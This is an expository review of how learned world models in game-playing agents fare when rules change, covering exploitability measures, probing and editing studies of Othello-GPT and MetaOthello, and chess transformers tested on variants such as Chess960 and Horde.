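# Exploitability of learned world models when the environment's rules change

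## World models, rule changes and three meanings of exploitability

A world model is what an agent has learned about the state of its environment and how that state changes. A chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model playing a text adventure can each have one in some form. It lets the agent act sensibly in situations that its training never contained. A world model can be wrong from the start about parts of the environment that the training data barely covered, or become wrong later, when the rules change and the agent keeps acting on the old ones. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) notes that earlier knowledge may turn out to be incomplete, apply only in part, or become obsolete.

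An agent with a wrong model is in some sense exploitable, but researchers measure exploitability in at least three ways, which can give completely different results for the same agent. Distinguishing them requires some formal terms.

### Environments, policies and planners

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. A full specification includes the states in which an episode can start. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

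Tic-tac-toe can illustrate all of this. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, and the agent plays O and moves second. A state is the board at the start of the agent's turn, and an action is an empty square. The transition puts an O there and then adds the opponent's next X. The reward is 1 when the agent completes a line, −1 when the opponent does, and 0 otherwise. Games last at most nine moves, so rewards need no discounting and γ can be 1.

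Treating the opponent as part of the transitions this way works as long as the opponent follows a fixed strategy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the same fact with the players' roles reversed, since fixing one player's policy turns the game into an ordinary single-agent environment for the other.

A policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Its return in one episode is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. J(π, M) is the expected return of π in environment M.

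A planner is the part of an agent that uses a world model to choose actions. In tic-tac-toe, it could try every empty square in the model, follow the replies to the end of the game, and take the square with the best outcome. It could also play thousands of games inside the model and train a policy on them. The game-playing system MuZero works roughly the first way, and the Dreamer family of agents works roughly the second way.

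### Forward models and implicit ones

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, "world model" normally means a forward model, an explicit component that predicts what comes next from the current state and an action. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built one for a car-racing game. They recorded 10,000 drives by an agent acting at random. One network learned to compress each video frame into 32 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 32 from the current ones, the driver's action and a memory of earlier frames. A controller with only 867 parameters then steered using the compressed frame and the second network's memory. It averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 at which the game counts as solved, compared with 632 without the predictive network. The model was trained without reward, which only the controller received. In a second experiment,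 on a game of dodging fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's simulation of the game.

An implicit world model is a representation of the environment's state inside a network that has no such component and was trained only to predict moves or text. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to continue lists of Othello moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activations.

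Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to define this sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. On their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified state of the world. They add that the network did not learn the model if an equally simple function could recover that state directly from the input, because the data already contained it. Perfect prediction is not enough either. A lookup table from move sequences to boards could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game.

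Their definition, which suits probing experiments, deliberately leaves out any ability to simulate actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition, suited to planning, that requires latent state, an account of how observations arise from it, and dynamics that depend on the agent's actions. A forward model can be run to predict a plan's return, but there is usually no way to get such a prediction from an implicit model, and its errors show up only in the moves or text that the network produces.

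### What can differ after training

When a new game differs from the ones an agent was trained on, the rules have changed if even a perfect model of the old rules would make wrong predictions about it. Otherwise, the game is an unfamiliar case under the old rules, and any failure comes from not having learned those rules fully.

| What differs | In tic-tac-toe | Rule change? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the positions met | X opens in a corner, after training in which X always opened in the centre | No |
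| The starting setup | The board starts with one X and one O on it | No |
| The transitions | A player's fourth mark makes that player's first mark vanish | Yes |
| The legal actions | Neither player may take the centre until every corner is full | Yes |
| The reward or goal | Completing a line loses the game (the "misère" version) | Yes |

Some cases don't fit neatly into this table. If the opponent's replies are part of the transitions, a new opponent changes the transitions even though the rules of tic-tac-toe stay the same. It is more useful to let "rules" mean the rules of the board and to treat a new opponent as a source of unfamiliar positions, because otherwise every loss to a new opponent would count as a rule change.

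It is also open to dispute whether changing the starting setup counts as a rule change. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game by its starting board, its rule for which moves are legal and its rule for updating the board after a move, so a new starting board makes a new game. Under the test above, a new starting board is not a rule change, because a model of the old moves still works unchanged. One of the paper's Othello variants is a rule change under both definitions. It keeps the starting board and the legality rule, but a move flips only the two outermost of the pieces it has trapped.

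Ying and colleagues instead draw the line by how deep a change goes. They treat perturbed dynamics, altered starting conditions and altered appearance as variations that leave the underlying rules alone, and put changed goals and core mechanics in a separate group. On the test used here, a small shift in the dynamics is still a rule change because it makes the old predictions slightly false, though it may be easy to adapt to. The test excludes changes of appearance alone, which *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) also lists separately, as changes in what the agent observes while the underlying state stays the same. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names what an agent must do when it gets no practice after the change: task generalisation when only the reward differs, and dynamics generalisation when only the transitions differ.

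Unfamiliarity and rule change are independent. When tic-tac-toe switches to misère, where three in a row loses, the agent may have seen every position many times, and every mark still lands where it expects. Nothing is out of distribution in the ordinary sense, but following the old plan now leads the agent toward a loss.

### The three quantities

Exploitability in the game theorist's sense measures what the worst possible opponent can do to a fixed policy. Let V be the value of the game, the result the agent can guarantee itself with perfect play, and let b be the best response, the opponent strategy that holds π to its lowest expected result v(π, b). Then

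E(π) = V − v(π, b).

Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, so V is 0. An agent that answers a corner opening on an edge square loses to a perfect X, so v(π, b) is −1 and its exploitability is 1. An agent that can always force at least a draw has an exploitability of 0. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff, which gives the same value in a zero-sum game. When a policy plays both seats, Timbers and colleagues average the shortfall over the two players.

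Finding b is the hard part. A computer can search every game of tic-tac-toe, but Timbers and colleagues report around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points for one form of poker and about 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. They therefore train an opponent against the frozen agent instead. This gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since a better opponent might exist.

The model gap concerns the agent's own forward model, M̂. It is the return that the model predicts for a plan, minus the return the plan earns in the real environment M:

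G(π) = J(π, M̂) − J(π, M).

A forward model might get tic-tac-toe right except that it treats three O's around a corner, such as squares 1, 2 and 4, as a winning line. The opponent, playing X, opens in the centre (5), the agent takes 1, and the opponent takes 9. The correct move is now a corner, which leads to a draw. Instead, the planner takes 2, which threatens the top row and forces X to block at 3, and then takes 4 for what the model counts as a win. In the real game, X then takes 7 and wins on the diagonal. The predicted return was 1 and the actual return was −1, so the gap is 2.

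*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes model exploitation as an overestimate of return by up to some bound C. *Plan To Predict* (2023) shows that if predicted returns are never off by more than C in either direction, a new plan whose predicted return exceeds the old plan's by at least 2C cannot be worse in reality. This is because the old plan's actual return can be at most C higher than predicted, and the new plan's at most C lower. The gap between predicted and actual returns is fairly simple to measure when the model can be run. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps on a simulated swinging robot, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. It suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step probably kept the gaps small.

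Policy loss is the price of keeping the old plan. If M′ is the environment after the rule change and ρ is the best policy for it, then

L(π) = J(ρ, M′) − J(π, M′).

*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) uses this definition for environments that change between deployments. For example, a tic-tac-toe opponent might open in the centre and then always take the square opposite the agent's last mark. Under ordinary rules the agent, playing O, wins by taking squares 1, 3 and 2 in that order. In misère the same moves complete the top row and lose. The agent's best possible result against this opponent in misère is a draw, so the policy loss is 0 − (−1) = 1.

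An agent should be compared with the best plan for the new rules, not with its own past results. *NovGrid* (2022) sorts rule changes by their effect on the best solution: barriers make it longer, shortcuts make it shorter, and a third class leaves it unchanged. A shortcut is easy to miss because the agent's return need not drop. Suppose a new rule lets O win with three marks around a corner. An agent that keeps playing for its usual draw gets the same return as before, but its policy loss is 1 because it could have won.

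When the rules change repeatedly, researchers add up the agent's losses across episodes. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) calls this sum dynamic regret when each episode's loss is measured against the best policy for that episode's environment. Static regret compares the agent with the single best fixed policy over all episodes. This standard is lenient when the rules change, because the fixed policy may do badly in half the episodes.

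### How the three come apart

Suppose an agent's training opponent always opened in the centre. The agent's model is exact for every position this opponent leads to and correctly predicts a draw, so its model gap is 0. If the agent has never learned how to answer a corner opening, its exploitability may still be 1. Conversely, a model that adds half a point to the value of every finished game has a gap of 0.5 for every policy, but it ranks the policies correctly, so a planner using it can play perfectly.

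For a planner, how the model ranks policies matters more than the exact values it predicts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation as a reversal, in which the model ranks two policies in the opposite order from the environment. The false corner causes a reversal because the model ranks the losing plan above the drawing one, but the half-point bonus does not. The paper proves that reversals are close to unavoidable. If two transition models differ anywhere in their ranking of a rich enough set of policies, such as all those that depend only on the current state, they rank at least one pair in opposite orders (leaving aside cases where every policy earns the same). We therefore learn little about a particular agent from the existence of a reversal, and need to know how large the reversals are and whether the planner is likely to encounter them.

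Policy loss and the model gap have a simple relation. Suppose π is the best plan according to the old model, and measure both gaps against the new environment M′. Then

L(π) ≤ G(π) − G(ρ).

In words, the loss is at most the amount by which the model overestimates the old plan plus the amount by which it underestimates the best new plan. An agent can observe the first term by following its plan and comparing results with predictions, but not the second, because it never tries the best new plan. The shortcut therefore goes unnoticed. Predictions match results in every game played, so G(π) is 0, and all the error lies in a line of play that the old model wrongly scores as a defeat. If every payoff is doubled instead, predictions are wrong whenever somebody wins, but the best plan doesn't change and the policy loss is 0.

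The size of a rule change also does not predict the loss. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) uses a task with two exits at opposite ends, worth 4 and 2. Cutting the first exit's reward from 4 to 1 changes the reward in only one place, but it reverses the right direction of travel across most of the map.

Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns both get the maximum exploitability score. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win, which separates the two. The amount of training needed comes up again with the attacks on Go programs.

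### Why prediction accuracy measures none of them

Most model-based methods train the model to predict accurately and then use it to pick actions. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys evidence that more accurate predictions often don't lead to better actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found the same in control tasks when accuracy was measured by the likelihood of one-step predictions. Control may depend on the model's accuracy in only one region of the environment, so a model that is accurate over most of the environment can still be inadequate for the task, while a mostly inaccurate one can be good enough.

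Average accuracy is a poor guide to exploitability and the model gap partly because it is measured on positions like those in the training data, while both quantities depend on the positions a planner or opponent chooses to reach. Suppose the false corner came up in one training position in a thousand. The tic-tac-toe model would then score 99.9% on fresh data of the same kind, but its planner would steer for the corner in every game where it could. An opponent looking for a best response selects positions in the same way.

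Small errors also add up over a long plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a bound for rewards between 0 and 1. Let d be the model's worst error for any state and action, measured as the share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states. The bound then allows reversals of up to roughly d/(1 − γ)², which is 100d when γ is 0.9 and 10,000d when γ is 0.99. If d is 0.001, the reversal can be up to about 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second, where no policy can earn more than 100 in total. Actual reversals may be much smaller. But d is a worst case, so it can be large even when the model's average error is small. In the model with the false corner, d is 1 because the model predicts that the game ends where it actually continues.

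A rule change breaks the connection altogether, because test data from before the change cannot reflect it. Even new data may not help if the score measures only how well the model predicts the next board. After the switch to misère, a model that predicts only the next board still predicts every mark correctly, but an agent that plans with it and the old reward can lose to the mirroring opponent by the sixth move.

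## What a network trained on game moves learns about the board

It is easier to check what a network has learned about a board game than what a chatbot has learned about the world, because researchers can write down the complete state of the board but not of the world that a text describes. They can also change the game's rules. Much of this research uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and all the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A single move can change squares far from where the disc lands, and a written list of moves does not record these flips.

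### Training on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the original Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models), to predict each move in an Othello game from the moves before it. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as D3 and C4, each encoded as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gave every legal move equal probability, and skill at the game didn't help.

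On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on only about 140,000 human championship games had an error rate of 5.17%.

To test whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers removed every training game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network was not relying on memorised games. However, the test used unfamiliar games under the same rules, and some of the boards may have come up in training through a different order of moves.

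### Reading the board with probes

After each layer, the network holds 512 numbers, its activations, for each move in the list. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from them whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of processing were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. A powerful enough probe could compute the board from the moves by itself, but an untrained network also passes on information about the moves, so the difference between the two error rates reflects what training added.

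Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes the board more simply than earlier results suggested. They trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes that used "black" and "white" instead.

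The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" because it predicts moves for both players, and the rules treat the two colours alike. Suppose a weighted sum of activations is positive when the disc on D3 is "mine" and negative when it is "yours". A black disc on D3 then makes the sum positive on black's turns and negative on white's. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its reading every turn, which a fixed weighted sum cannot do. The earlier linear probes therefore failed because of the labels the researchers had chosen. In general, a failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

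### Editing the board inside the network

Even when a probe can recover the board state from a network's activations, the network may not use that information to make its predictions. To test this, Li and colleagues ran the network on a partial game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the middle of the network onward, because later layers would otherwise restore the original board state. If the predictions depend on this internal board, they should now match the legal moves on the edited one.

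To measure this, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and added up the wrong moves and the missing ones. Editing the activations reduced the average from 2.68 errors per case to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have appeared in training, so the network must have been combining facts about individual squares in a way that still worked far from its training data.

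Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler edit. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Even very small networks learn something about the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that linear probes can read this information in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that brings in information from earlier moves. But it also reports that the network used the board information only in certain layers and at certain game lengths. Editing the board information that probes read in a chess-playing network barely changes its choice of move.

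Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven had an error rate below 0.1%. With only 2 million games, models trained from scratch still made illegal predictions 8–16% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 2.8–6.2% even with the full training set, whereas it would have been under 0.2% if the second move had been as easy as the first.

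They then compared the models' internal features by learning a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. After mapping, the similarity was 93% for GPT-2 and Bart on random games and 69% for Bart and T5 on championship games. They also report up to 99% accuracy in matching features to board positions without labelled examples, and consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models learn the board. The similarity scores seem less convincing than the edits. The final layer feeds directly into the predicted moves, so models that predict the same legal moves should have similar features there whether or not they compute the whole board.

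### Many local rules and only part of the board

Othello-GPT may not have learned the rules as a person would state them. A simple program would keep a board in memory and apply the flips after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about one layer per move to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. It must therefore use some shortcut to work out the current board from the whole list of moves.

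Researchers who traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT describe the shortcut as a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, fires when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is often right, but the neuron also fires when B4 or C4 has the wrong colour, and later layers must correct the mistake. The rule applies only to that part of the board. About 600 other neurons each recognise patterns that make a particular move legal. The researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside the heuristics.

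A person told that trapped discs no longer flip can change one rule and apply it everywhere. If the network has learned flipping as many separate rules for separate squares, it would presumably have to relearn them one by one. The neuron study did not test this, so it remains an inference from the network's structure.

The network doesn't always derive legal moves from the board. From about move 30 onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common toward the end of the game. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network uses both the board and simpler cues.

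Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, looked for edits to the network's internal board that fail. In one position, flipping the disc on A1 also flipped the one on B2, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was still a legal move. The directions for neighbouring squares overlap, although it's unclear whether the overlap is in the network or only in the probe. Baldwin also replaced the entire internal board with one from a different game, about 28,000 times. The replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, even though probes read the board most accurately at layer 6.

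Baldwin then trained a network on games in which each player had a favourite corner and chose the available move closest to it 80% of the time. Probes identified the favourite corner with 99% accuracy, but they also reached 93% on a network that had not been trained on such games, because a player's habits show in the position of the discs. Attempts to change the favourite corner inside the network disturbed its representation of the board and never fully reversed the preference. In this network, information about how a player behaves was mixed with information about where the discs were. A new opponent could therefore cause errors that look like mistakes about the board, although Baldwin did not test this.

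### What the network uses when it learns something new

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board for the task it was trained on. After a rule change, it would also matter whether new learning builds on that representation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) measure this with an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another.

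One test of whether the network's new learning builds on the board starts by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1. A copy of the network is trained further on 100 move sequences, each paired with the label of the board it leads to, and then labels other sequences. This is repeated with 100 sets of random labels. If new learning builds on the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same label in almost every copy, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different labels. Each property is scored separately, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

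Five types of network trained on Othello gave a legal move as their top prediction at least 99.2% of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the game therefore made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. It had the same effect on the other four types, though it made them better at treating the same board alike.

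The networks mostly confused boards that allow the same moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves, compared with 0.62 for pairs with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the complete board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. They conclude that it recovers "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

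They found a similar gap in physics. A transformer trained on simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they gave a simple model the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

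The board scores depend heavily on the amount of further training. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's score for telling boards apart rose to 0.85, while its score for treating the same board alike fell to 0.58. Random labels are also an unusual thing to learn, and training on Othello helped a lot on more natural tasks. For example, it raised the transformer's accuracy at saying which colour had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%. New learning can therefore draw on the network's board, but with few examples it may use something narrower.

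A network that has learned only part of the board's state can lack information it needs after a rule change. In tic-tac-toe, the legal moves before anyone has won are the empty squares, so a network that predicts them needs to know very little about who owns which mark. If a new rule says that a player's fourth mark removes that player's first, then which squares are empty depends on who placed each mark and in what order. Two positions that looked equivalent under the old rules may therefore need different moves under the new ones.

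### One network, two sets of rules

Othello-GPT saw only one game. Chawla and colleagues trained networks of the same size on two games at once, which makes it possible to see what happens when one list of moves leads to two different boards. Their MetaOthello experiments use four games, each defined by its starting board, its legal moves and the effect of a move:

| Game | Starting board | Legal moves | Effect of a move |
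|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Four discs in the centre | Must trap an opposing disc | Flips every trapped disc |
| NoMidFlip | As in Classic | As in Classic | Flips only the two outermost trapped discs |
| DelFlank | Discs spread apart | Must be next to one of the player's own discs | Removes trapped discs |
| Iago | As in Classic | As in Classic | As in Classic, but with the names of the squares scrambled |

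Classic and NoMidFlip give the same board until a move traps three or more discs in a line. If it traps five, Classic flips all five and NoMidFlip flips only the two at the ends. The same sequence of moves may remain legal in both games long after that, even though the boards differ.

Each mixed network trained on 20 million games of each kind, with no label identifying the kind. The networks learned both games well, scoring above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the predicted probabilities are exactly right and 0 means random guessing.

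The networks mostly used one shared internal board rather than a separate one for each game. The directions that probes found for Classic and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical. For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after the researchers rotated one set of directions to fit the other. Rotating random directions in the same way brings them to 0.68, so only part of the similarity after rotation is evidence of shared structure. The researchers found stronger evidence when they edited the internal board in the other game, where directions learned from Classic worked almost as well as that game's own directions.

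With Iago, the similarity was close to zero before rotation and 0.98 after it. The researchers could also feed in a Classic game, rotate the activations at any layer except the last, and get nearly perfect predictions for the matching Iago game. The network had evidently learned the structure that the two games share, regardless of how the squares are named.

### The switch between rule sets

When a list of moves is legal in both games, the ideal prediction is an average of the predictions for each game, weighted by how likely each game is. Suppose Classic and NoMidFlip are equally likely and each allows ten next moves, eight of which are the same. Each shared move should get a probability of 0.1, and each of the four moves legal in only one game should get 0.05. If the network assigned all probability to Classic, the two moves legal only in NoMidFlip would get a probability of 0.

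Chawla and colleagues looked for where the network identifies the game being played. Up to layer 4, probes for the game did no better than a simple probe that had only the list of moves. From layer 5 onward, they were about 90% accurate. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier moves, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. The feed-forward part of layer 4 amplifies a faint signal about the game roughly fivefold. One of the eight attention heads in layer 5 then passes it to the later layers.

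The signal is strong for squares where the two games imply different discs and almost absent elsewhere. The network can therefore use the same representation of most of the board for both games, with extra processing only for the squares that differ.

To test whether this circuit controls the predictions, the researchers pushed its activations toward one game or the other on new lists of moves that were legal in both. They then measured how much of the probability on moves legal in only one game went to Classic's moves. Without a push, Classic's share was 0.48, which shows almost no preference. Pushing toward Classic raised it to 0.68, and pushing toward NoMidFlip reduced it to 0.01. The push toward Classic had less effect, since a complete switch would have brought the share close to 1. A similar push on another attention head in layer 5 had no effect. The moves stayed the same throughout,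 so the push changed only which rules the network applied.

Disabling the circuit had little effect on overall performance. The probability the network assigned to legal moves fell from 0.999 to 0.964, while the probability it assigned to moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. Such a fault would barely change average accuracy, because the same moves are usually legal in both games.

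A move that is legal in Classic but not in NoMidFlip should reduce the probability of NoMidFlip to zero. The network's internal estimate did fall after such moves, most reliably in layers 5 and 6, but this response became weaker and less dependable as the game went on.

### When one rule set has become improbable

Classic and DelFlank behave differently in a mixed network because their games rarely stay compatible for long. DelFlank allows many more moves, so a random DelFlank game soon includes a move that Classic forbids. Of 20 million such games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most one beyond move 12.

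A long list of moves that is legal in both games is strong evidence that the game is Classic. Suppose Classic allows eight moves at every turn and DelFlank allows 16. Random play would then produce any given ten-move list that is legal in both games 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as often under Classic as under DelFlank. The network therefore does best to predict as if the game were Classic, even though every move in the list is also legal in DelFlank.

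By layer 5, the network has already mostly stopped tracking the board implied by the less likely rules, DelFlank. Probes at that layer read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy on these lists but the DelFlank board with only about 67%, although the DelFlank probes are accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. For comparison, always guessing "empty" is right about 53% of the time in ordinary Othello.

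Pushing the activations toward DelFlank at layer 5 had almost no effect. At layers 2 and 3, the same push shifted predictions toward moves that are legal in DelFlank, strongly in the opening and less so by move 30. It also made the DelFlank board easier to read at layer 5, where accuracy rose from 67.1% to 77.4% after a push at layer 2. The information needed to rebuild the discarded board was therefore still partly available in the network, but only before its activations settled on Classic.

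This suggests how a rule change could go unnoticed when the new game at first looks like the old one. It is an inference, because no rules changed during these experiments and the network had trained on both games. Suppose an agent knows two sets of rules and the environment switches to the less likely one. If the first moves fit both, a network like this one might represent only the board position under the old rules. When a move ruled out the old game, the network would have to rebuild the position under the new rules from a poor starting point, and a correction in its later layers might come too late.

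The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. The two games were equally common in training, so DelFlank became improbable only because of the moves. After a real rule change, an agent would usually have far more experience of the old rules, which would make the new ones less probable from the start. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures and trained each network once, so the size of this effect is unknown.

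An agent that has never seen the new rules faces an even harder problem because it has no second rule set to switch to. MetaOthello can't show how such an agent would behave. Studying that requires training a network on one game and testing it on another, as researchers have done with a chess transformer and chess variants.

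## How trained agents perform when the setup, the goal or the rules change

Chess variants share a board, pieces and notation, so researchers can show a network positions from a variant it never trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a 270-million-parameter transformer this way. Unlike Othello-GPT, which had to work out the board from a list of moves, this network receives the current board as a line of text. It then gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves without searching ahead, and it can choose an illegal move.

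### Boards missing from the training data

The network learned to copy the move that Stockfish, a search-based chess engine, picked as best in each of about 528 million positions. The positions came from about 10 million games on Lichess, a free online chess server.

A pawn that reaches the far side of the board turns into another piece, usually a queen, so ordinary games sometimes contain three white queens, or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. Mészáros and colleagues removed all such positions, about 2.5 million, from the training data and tested on others like them. They also tested on shuffled starting positions and on artificial boards with 3–15 white knights, 2–4 white rooks and the two kings. Each test set has about 1,000 boards.

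| Test set | Legal | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with excluded boards | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
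| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

A typical board has about 30 legal moves, so a random output would be legal less than 2% of the time. In all four of its illegal moves on the puzzles with excluded boards, the network moved a pinned piece, which must stay put because it shields its own king. It made a legal move in the other 338 positions that contained a pin.

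Whether a move is legal usually depends on one piece and the squares it crosses, and a third queen doesn't change how a bishop moves. The network can probably get legality right by combining local facts it has already learned, much as Othello-GPT did on boards that no legal game can reach. But a move's quality depends on the whole board, and the network matched Stockfish's first choice only 30.5% of the time on boards with too many pieces of one type, compared with 56.3% on ordinary positions.

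Move-quality scores are hard to compare across test sets. Each puzzle has only one good move, which makes Stockfish's choice easier to match. A starting position has several good moves but at most 20 legal ones, so most legal moves rank in the top ten.

The gap between making legal moves and matching Stockfish is widest on the boards full of knights and rooks, where 90.2% of moves were legal but only 2% were Stockfish's first choice. These boards offer roughly 60 or 70 legal moves, so choosing among them at random would match Stockfish about as often. The network has clearly stopped choosing moves as Stockfish does, but the 2% figure doesn't measure how often it would fail to win, because White is so far ahead that many different moves presumably win.

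### Chess960 and Horde

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, identically for both players, and keeps the same goal. By the test used earlier, it is an unfamiliar setup, not a rule change. Horde changes both the setup and one player's goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything White has. White still wins by checkmate.

| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
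| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 | 1178 ± 68 |
| Share of Lichess players it beats on rating | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Average rating of its opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Score against weakened engines | 61% | 36% | 15% |

Small differences in how often the network makes legal moves add up over a game. If errors are independent, the network would play 40 moves without an illegal one in 97% of standard games, 77% of Chess960 games and 19% of Horde games.

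The Lichess ratings suggest that the network plays Chess960 as well as standard chess. However, Lichess rates each variant separately, and the researchers could not control who played against the network. Its Chess960 opponents had much higher ratings. The network played people in 57% of its Chess960 games and 14% of its standard games, and bots in the rest.

In a better-controlled comparison, a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, even though Stockfish had already played the first ten moves for both sides in each Chess960 game. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that search works equally well from any setup, whereas people also rely on openings they have memorised. If so, ratings earned against people understate how much worse the network plays in Chess960, because its human opponents play worse too.

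The network still favored its old opening moves. In the 959 Chess960 starting positions, it advanced the pawn on d2 or c2 two squares 695 times, while Stockfish did so 267 times.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, gives weaker evidence of memorisation inside a different chess network of the same size. The researchers trained probes to detect six strategic ideas in ordinary positions. On Chess960 positions, the accuracy of their best type of probe fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, for example from 83.6% to 72.4% for strong knight squares. They conclude that the network had memorised patterns. But probes trained on Chess960 itself reached only 72.5% for strong knight squares, so these positions may be harder to classify, or the 240 examples may have been too few.

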